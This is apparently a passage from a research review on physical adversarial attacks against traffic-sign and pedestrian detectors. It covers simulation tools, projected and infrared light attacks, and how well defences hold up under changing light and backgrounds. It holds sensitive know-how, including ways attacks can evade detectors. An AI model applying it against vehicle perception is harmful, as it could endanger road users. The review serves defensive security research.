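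*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used 80 places in CARLA, a driving simulator, with four kinds of light, eight distances, six camera heights and 36 directions. It kept 20 of the places for testing, so the camouflage had to work against backgrounds that weren't used to design it. Combining all the conditions at those 20 places would give 138,240 views. But the light levels are identified only by names such as "overcast noon" and "sunny dawn or dusk", and the simulation can't show whether real light at those times would have the same effect.

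### Reconstructed scenes and the operational envelope

A reconstructed scene lets testers move a virtual camera through a model of a real place. *AdvScene*, published in May 2026, builds this model from photographs taken from many angles, using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the place as a large collection of soft, coloured blobs. It then computes a patch for one view, attaches the patch to the object in the reconstruction, and renders the scene from new positions.

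The goal is to map the patch's operational envelope, which they write as

E = {θ ∈ Θ : S(θ) = 1}

Θ is the set of all viewing conditions in the test. For each condition θ, S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. In *AdvScene*, θ includes the camera's direction, its position relative to the object, its zoom and small shifts of the image, but not illuminance.

To check the method, the researchers attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each scene about 305 times on average. They then rendered the reconstructions from the same positions. For comparison, they also warped a flat image of the patch to fit each view and pasted it in. The table gives targeted success rates for some of the distances and angles.

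| Distance and viewing angle | Real photographs | *AdvScene* | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1 to 3 m, 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| 3 m or more, 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All views | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

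The researchers report 99.30% agreement with the real photographs for the rendered images, compared with 93.54% for the edited images. These figures are 100% minus the difference between the average success rates in the last row, so they don't measure how often individual images gave the same result as the real photographs. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the averages, as they did for the edited images, which badly overestimated the attack's success rate at close, steep angles and underestimated it in most other views.

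*AdvScene* handled those steep angles far better. Beyond 3 metres, however, it overestimated the success rate by about 15 to 17 percentage points, and the edited images were closer to the real result. The researchers suggest that reconstruction errors matter more when the object covers fewer pixels. This weakness is important for road signs, which a car's camera usually sees from more than 3 metres away.

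The main tests used 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, and rendered each scene from 2,457 views. Targeted attacks on the everyday objects worked best near the view used to compute the patch, and success dropped sharply as the camera moved away. Rotating the camera around its line of sight mattered less, because the patch kept its shape and size.

In the driving scenes, the envelopes were lopsided. Moving the camera one way could turn the sign edge-on or push it out of the picture, while moving it the other way did less harm. The envelopes also differed between YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, even though both detectors received the same views.

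Larger patches raised the success rate but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles. Expectation over transformation made attacks work under a considerably wider range of conditions, mainly because it included changes in geometry. No version in the comparison varied only brightness, so the results don't show how much preparing an attack for different lighting would help.

The researchers varied the nine aspects of the view one at a time, so the sweeps also provide little evidence about how those aspects interact. They list lighting, shadows, weather and reflections as factors for future work. Ordinary Gaussian splatting makes these hard to add, because it stores each surface's colour together with the light that fell on it when it was photographed. Lou and colleagues separate the two, which lets them relight an object. They use an image-generating model to relight the background,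 so its appearance is a plausible guess rather than a calculation from measured light.

### What UNDREAM lets a tester control

Game engines such as Unreal Engine produce realistic images, but they can't calculate how a small change to an object's surface would change a recognition model's output. Researchers therefore often compute an adversarial pattern outside the simulator, and it may stop working under the simulated light. *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) describes UNDREAM, a tool that addresses this problem by computing patterns inside the simulated scene.

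UNDREAM connects Unreal Engine to Mitsuba, a renderer that can do this calculation. Unreal Engine draws the scene, the model makes its prediction, and Mitsuba calculates how to adjust the pattern. UNDREAM then puts the adjusted pattern into the Unreal scene and repeats the process.

A tester can control the weather, lighting, background, camera path and movement of objects, which would be enough to build all 60 cells of the design above. The published demonstrations cover only a park and a city in sunny, cloudy, dark and rainy conditions. The strongest attacks reduced the classification accuracy of one model, DETR, from 100% to 9.5%. For detection, the text says average precision fell to 6.9%, but the lowest value in the results table is 14.3%.

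Phute and colleagues don't break these results down by lighting or weather, give lux values, or compare the images with real photographs. UNDREAM lets researchers test many kinds of light, but the published results don't show how light affects an attack.

### Checking simulated light against real light

A realistic image can still have the wrong amount of light. *Impacts of Illuminance and Correlated Color Temperature on Cognitive Performance* (2024), a study of virtual offices, reports that users can't accurately read the lux on a surface in Unreal Engine 4.26, the version on which CARLA runs. Its researchers set their light levels with separate lighting-design software. They cite earlier work in which Unreal Engine reproduced the distribution of light correctly after calibration. UNDREAM uses a newer version of the engine with a different lighting system, which would need its own check.

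Lyu, Goossens and colleagues (2022) give a good example of such a check in *Accurate smartphone camera simulation using 3D scenes*. They built a box with coloured walls, measured the lamp's spectrum and the reflectance of each surface, and photographed the box with a phone. They then simulated the same box and camera.

After the researchers fitted a correction for the sensor, the simulated colours matched the real ones to within 8.9%. The simulation also made the image about 60% darker near the edge than at the centre, but the real difference was about 70%, so the simulated edge was about a third too bright. The researchers used the measured values from then on. This was a small indoor scene with one lamp, and they knew far more about it than a tester would know about a street.

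*A 3D Simulator for Passive SPAD Imaging* (2026) presents a simulator for cameras that count individual photons and compares its images with real ones at several light levels, measured at the scene. As the light dimmed, the white blades of a fan became harder to distinguish from the background in both the real and the simulated images.

A projected attack needs a similar comparison with the projector on, at several ambient light levels, because a small error in the light ratio can decide whether the attack works. The comparison should include the model's errors as well as pixel values. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) reports that printed patterns computed in simulation to mislead a robot also worked on real objects in dim, bright and changing light. They were slightly less effective than in simulation, which the paper attributes to lighting, shadows and printing.

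Until someone makes that comparison for projections, a simulator is most useful for deciding what to film. A tester could simulate all 60 cells with many camera positions, find the light levels where the success rate changes fastest against each background, and run most of the physical trials there. The tester could then run a few trials in the remaining cells to check for failures the simulator missed.

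## Which defences hold when lighting and background change?

No published defence has held up across a wide range of measured light levels and backgrounds. An infrared filter on the camera completely stopped an infrared attack, but it can't stop an attack that uses visible light. Retrained classifiers mostly resisted the stop-sign projection between 120 and 600 lux, but nobody computed new patterns to fool the retrained classifiers. That omission matters for most of the results below, because an attacker who knows the defence and designs the perturbation to beat it (an adaptive attacker) usually does much better.

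### Changing the scene

The simplest defence against a projector is to light the sign more brightly. The stop-sign experiments in effect tested this with a floodlight. At 600 lux, the attack mostly failed against YOLOv3, but Lisa-CNN still did not recognise the sign in more than half of the frames. An attacker could also use a stronger projector, and extra light does not change the contrast of a printed patch. Added light has less effect on surfaces near saturation, but a sign that saturates the camera loses the contrast of its own lettering.

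Another change to the scene that might counter infrared attacks is building an infrared-absorbing film into the sign. Zimmer and colleagues found that such films made a speed limit sign harder to recognise in ordinary light, but did not give an error rate.

### Filtering infrared at the camera

Kühr and colleagues photographed their spinning infrared display with two cameras that had the same sensor, one with an infrared filter and one without. For both shapes they displayed, two classifiers misclassified every image from the unfiltered camera and correctly classified every image from the filtered one. Because only the filter differed, this is strong evidence that the filter caused the improvement.

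The filter should work equally well at any light level and against any background, because it removes the attacker's light before the sensor combines it with light from the rest of the scene. Kühr and colleagues did not vary the light in this comparison, but the optics make a different result unlikely if the filter blocks the attacker's wavelength.

A filter reduces the camera's sensitivity at night, but neither infrared team measured how many more signs or lane markings a filtered camera would miss in the dark. A car maker would need that figure to judge how serious the drawback is. Fitting filters to cars already on the road may also be impractical.

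### Adversarial training at five light levels

Adversarial training adds attacked images to a model's training data, with their correct labels. Lovisotto and colleagues used a quick digital attack to make these images:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, and L is the loss, which is high when the model is wrong. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the effect of each pixel on the loss, and its sign gives the direction to change that pixel. The step size ε sets how much each pixel changes. The training images therefore contained digital noise, not projected light.

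For Lisa-CNN, the attack's success rate at 120 lux fell from 100% to 0.06%, and it stayed below 1% at all five light levels. The results for Gtsrb-CNN were less consistent. The table gives the share of frames in which the pattern made for the original Gtsrb-CNN fooled each version of the classifier.

| Ambient light (lux) | Original | Retrained without a defence | Adversarially trained | Original with randomised input |
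|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 99.96% | 0.0% | 20.23% | 99.55% |
| 180 | 90.53% | 0.0% | 23.57% | 90.02% |
| 300 | 56.51% | 0.0% | 48.18% | 86.78% |
| 440 | 56.34% | 0.0% | 40.24% | 82.96% |
| 600 | 12.79% | 0.0% | 10.91% | 51.37% |

In the second results column, ordinary retraining did better than adversarial training for Gtsrb-CNN and about as well for Lisa-CNN. These results undermine Lovisotto and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training is a suitable defence. Any retraining probably replaces the weaknesses that the patterns exploited with different ones, which an attacker with access to the new classifier could look for.

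Another odd result is that the adversarially trained Gtsrb-CNN failed more often at 300 lux than at 120 lux, even though the projection was stronger at 120 lux. The brighter room alone can't explain this, because patterns made for the other three models never measurably fooled this classifier at any light level. The researchers computed a new pattern for each level, so the five rows differ in pattern as well as light. The 300 lux pattern may have worked better against the retrained classifier. Separating the effect of the pattern from that of the light would require testing several patterns at each level.

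Zimmer and colleagues found that adversarial training gave only partial protection against simulated infrared attacks. At 10 lux, it lowered the success rate of untargeted attacks from 95.16% to 62.89%. Smoothing the image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours lowered the rate to 61.77%. They did not repeat these tests in brighter light, where the attack is weaker.

### Randomised input and SentiNet

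Input randomisation resizes each image by a random amount and pads the edges, which is meant to disrupt a finely tuned pattern. It made no useful difference in dim light. The stop-sign patterns had already been optimised to withstand changes of size and position, using expectation over transformation.

In brighter light, randomisation made the classifiers less accurate. At 600 lux, it raised Gtsrb-CNN's error rate from 12.79% to 51.37% and Lisa-CNN's from 69.05% to 95.71%. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute this to the original classifiers' training, which lacked the variation needed to cope with resized images. If so, many of the errors at 600 lux came mainly from the defence rather than the projection.

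In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) found the same problem without any projection. When they applied random resizing and padding to classifiers for German traffic signs, accuracy on unattacked images fell by about 22 percentage points for two convolutional networks but by only 3 to 4 points for two transformers, so the loss depends heavily on the model.

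SentiNet, the third defence in the stop-sign experiments, is a separate detector for physical attacks. It finds the part of an image that most influences the classifier and pastes it onto other images. If that part changes their labels too, SentiNet flags the original image as an attack. This can detect a small sticker, but the projection covered the whole sign, so there was no small region to find. SentiNet missed 93% to 100% of the attacked frames, with no clear trend across the five light levels.

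### Training for varied light and backgrounds

Training on varied lighting can work well against the kind of light it covers. When Watanabe and colleagues varied colours and brightness in a robot's training images, the spotlight attack lost almost all its effect in simulation, though the robot also became worse at using colour.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues tried to get a similar benefit without altering the images. Their method, LAMDA, uses written descriptions of each sign's features, such as its shape, border and symbols. During training, it pushes the classifier's internal representation of an image towards the description of the correct sign. The descriptions aren't needed afterwards, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

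LAMDA was compared with nine other defences on simulated shadows, simulated spots of natural light and printed-style patches. The table gives results for German signs and a ResNet-18 classifier. The first row shows accuracy, and the other rows show changes in percentage points.

| Training or defence | Unattacked | Light spot | Shadow | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.0% | 75.8% | 61.4% | 50.4% |
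| Blur and noise added to training images | −3.2 | −7.1 | −12.6 | −6.1 |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Random resizing and padding | −22.0 | −8.3 | −29.4 | +0.7 |
| LAMDA | +4.0 | +3.6 | +12.5 | +4.4 |

Histogram equalisation, which spreads an image's brightness values more evenly, made no difference here, except that it helped one of the transformers by about 5 points against light spots and shadows. Training with blur and noise made ResNet-18 more vulnerable to shadows, so a model can evidently become less tolerant of one kind of image change while learning to tolerate another.

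LAMDA improved accuracy against all three attacks on every classifier and both sets of signs. Replacing the descriptions with irrelevant text lowered accuracy under shadows to below that of ordinary training, so the content of the descriptions seems to matter. But the protection is modest. With LAMDA, the four classifiers still misread about a quarter to a third of the shadowed German signs, and roughly half of the US signs under light spots.

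Those errors are also likely to understate the danger, because the researchers computed every attack against a classifier other than the one being tested and left adaptive attackers to future work. For their physical test, they photographed a printed patch at four distances. Four LAMDA classifiers gave 12 correct answers out of 16, compared with 6 for ordinary training. The simulated shadows and light spots have no lux values, and the physical test did not vary the light.

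There is even less evidence on training with varied backgrounds, because none of these studies trained a model on varied scenes and then tested whether an attack on the object failed in a new one. The earlier margin example suggests a drawback similar to the loss of colour. In that example, the attack failed in front of the street only because the context added 2 units to the margin. A model that had learned to ignore the street would lose those 2 units and misread the sign, unless its training also strengthened the evidence from the object. The same model would do better in front of the shop window, where the context was misleading.

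### Patch defences in edited images and in print

Most defences against printed patches try to find the patch and erase or smooth it before the image reaches the detector. Zheng and colleagues compared nine such defences on edited images, using 11 object detectors, and ran a narrower test of two methods with mathematical guarantees. The table shows average precision at finding people with six of the nine defences. Higher scores are better.

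| Defence | How it looks for a patch | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | Areas unlike ordinary images | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Regions that differ in meaning from the rest of the scene | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | A detector trained on patches | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Areas with sharp pixel changes | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| SAC | A segmentation model trained on patches | 60.9 | 20.6 |
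| Jedi | Areas with unusually complex detail | 58.9 | 19.0 |

PAD almost tied for first place on the edited images, but many other defences outperformed it when the researchers photographed printed patches. PAD found and removed the patches, but it also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. It was also too slow for a moving vehicle, taking about 30 seconds per image compared with 71 milliseconds for NutNet.

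The physical test used five light levels, and the defences did better as the light increased. The attacks also weakened, so some of that improvement would have happened without a defence. To measure a defence's own contribution, researchers would need to subtract the undefended detector's score at each light level. The 540 photographs covered 30 patches, an average of 18 per patch. That is too few to test each patch at every combination of five light levels, three distances and just two angles, so the results can't show whether a defence that works in bright light at 3 metres would also work in bright light at 9 metres.

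Zheng and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers on edited images. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD remained relatively robust. They attribute this to PAD's complexity, which makes it hard to compute how each pixel affects the result. This is weak reassurance, since an attacker can search by trial and error instead, as in the infrared attack.

The two methods with guarantees rely on strict limits on the number and size of patches, which a projection over a whole sign would break. Even against a single patch within those limits, both scored about 69 to 71 on two detectors, compared with 86 to 87 for NutNet.

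### When the pattern covers most of the object

A defence that looks for a patch may fail when the pattern covers nearly the whole person. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested nine defences on people wearing printed shirts and trousers. They made one set of clothes to fool the undefended detector, another to fool an adversarially trained detector, and a joint set to fool three versions at once. The table gives physical attack success rates for Faster R-CNN, so lower numbers here mean a better defence.

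| Defence | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for the adversarially trained detector | Joint set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 83.6% | 87.5% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |

Adversarial training looked almost perfect until the attacker adapted to it. The stop-sign tests include no adaptive attack like the one in the middle column, so the 0.06% for Lisa-CNN deserves the same caution as the 5.5% here. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports a perfect defence against two kinds of adversarial clothing in recorded videos, using adversarial training with an added processing step. Those clothes had also been designed for undefended detectors.

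NAPGuard's results were identical to those with no defence, although it had done well on ordinary patches. Jedi was the best of the nine defences against the joint set in simulation but only fifth on real clothes, a drop that Zhang and colleagues attribute to unrealistic rendering. PAD fell for a different reason, but both cases show that a good result in edited or rendered images does not reliably predict a defence's physical ranking.

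Zhang and colleagues varied distance and viewing angle but not lighting. They also did not test projections, though a pattern of light across a whole sign would pose a similar problem for a patch detector.

### Counting the shapes on a sign

Zimmer and colleagues designed a detector specifically for their infrared attack, which leaves many small squares on a sign. The detector uses software called Segment Anything to divide the image into separate shapes, and raises an alarm if there are more than a chosen number.

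They measured its performance with the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

where precision, P, is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of attacks that the detector catches.

| Setting | Alarm threshold | Unattacked images accepted | Attacks missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary camera | 22 shapes | 100% | 2.05% | 99% |
| Moving car | 9 shapes | 96.63% | 25.3% | 85% |

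In the stationary tests, the detector missed 2.49% of attacks in the basement and 2.56% in the car park. This is one of the few direct comparisons of a defence in two places at about the same illuminance. The miss rate barely changed with the background, perhaps because the detector analyses the sign rather than the whole scene.

The headline score of 99% is optimistic for a car. The researchers chose each threshold using the same images they tested it on, and the stationary set had only 54 unattacked images. A vehicle would also need a rule for changing the threshold as it approached a sign, because distant signs cover few pixels and the software finds fewer shapes in them.

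F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test, and both sets contained far more attacked images than unattacked ones. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 sign images on real roads show an attack. At the rates for the moving car, the detector would catch about 7 and raise about 337 false alarms, so the car could not safely brake at every alarm.

Kühr and colleagues built a detector that looks for the magenta fringe infrared light leaves around overexposed areas on their sensor. It raised only two false alarms in about 27,000 unattacked images. But it caught as few as about 55% of the attacks with smaller displays, and it would need recalibrating for a sensor that records infrared as a different colour.

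Neither detector was tested against an attacker trying to avoid it. An attacker might evade the shape counter by using fewer squares. In simulation, untargeted infrared attacks on German signs still succeeded about 90% of the time with a sixth of the usual number of squares.

### Checks across frames, models and sensors

A car can compare successive frames and treat a sign's label as unreliable if it keeps changing. This helps most when an attack barely works, for example when ambient light is beginning to wash out a projection. In light that favours the attack, the classifier may give the same wrong label throughout. Zimmer and colleagues describe a drive in which only one of 163 frames broke the pattern of misreadings, and they expect consistency checks to have little effect on their attack.

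The memory that Wang and colleagues found in commercial systems helps against attacks that hide a sign, but it also preserves false signs.

Comparing the outputs of several classifiers makes an attack harder if the attacker doesn't know all of them. The projected patterns of Li and colleagues, for example, worked much less often on classifiers they weren't designed for. A vote among well-known classifiers would therefore give less protection than one that included a private model.

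A check can also compare an image's meaning with the features the classifier uses. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested one such method, ContraNet, on altered traffic signs. ContraNet caught the attacks without text but missed those with text.

Two cameras, one with an infrared filter and one without, would give a clearer warning of an infrared attack. In Kühr and colleagues' comparison, the two cameras would have produced different results for every image. The car could rely on the filtered camera by day and the other at night, but neither infrared team tested such a pair. A map of speed limits could expose a false sign in any light. But maps go out of date, and Zimmer and colleagues expect that a car would probably brake if it detected a 20 km/h sign where its map listed 80.

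### Accuracy costs and untested conditions

| Defence | Cost without an attack | Important conditions not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared filter | Not measured; weaker vision in low light | Loss of accuracy at night |
| Adversarial training for stop signs | 0.35 to 0.39 points of accuracy | Adaptive attacks, daylight, several backgrounds |
| Median smoothing against infrared | 2.2 points of accuracy | Physical attacks, light above 10 lux |
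| Random resizing and padding | Up to 22.6 points on German signs | Models trained for it, in measured light |
| SentiNet | No false-alarm rate given for the stop-sign tests | Object detectors, daylight |
| LAMDA | 0.2 points at worst, with gains in seven of eight tests | Adaptive attacks, physical light attacks |
| NAPGuard | About 1 point of average precision on people in randomly patterned clothes | Projected light, measured lux |
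| SAC | About 40 points on the same clothes | Projected light, measured lux |
| Shape counting | False alarms on 3.4% of images from a moving car | Adaptive attacks, night, full sun |
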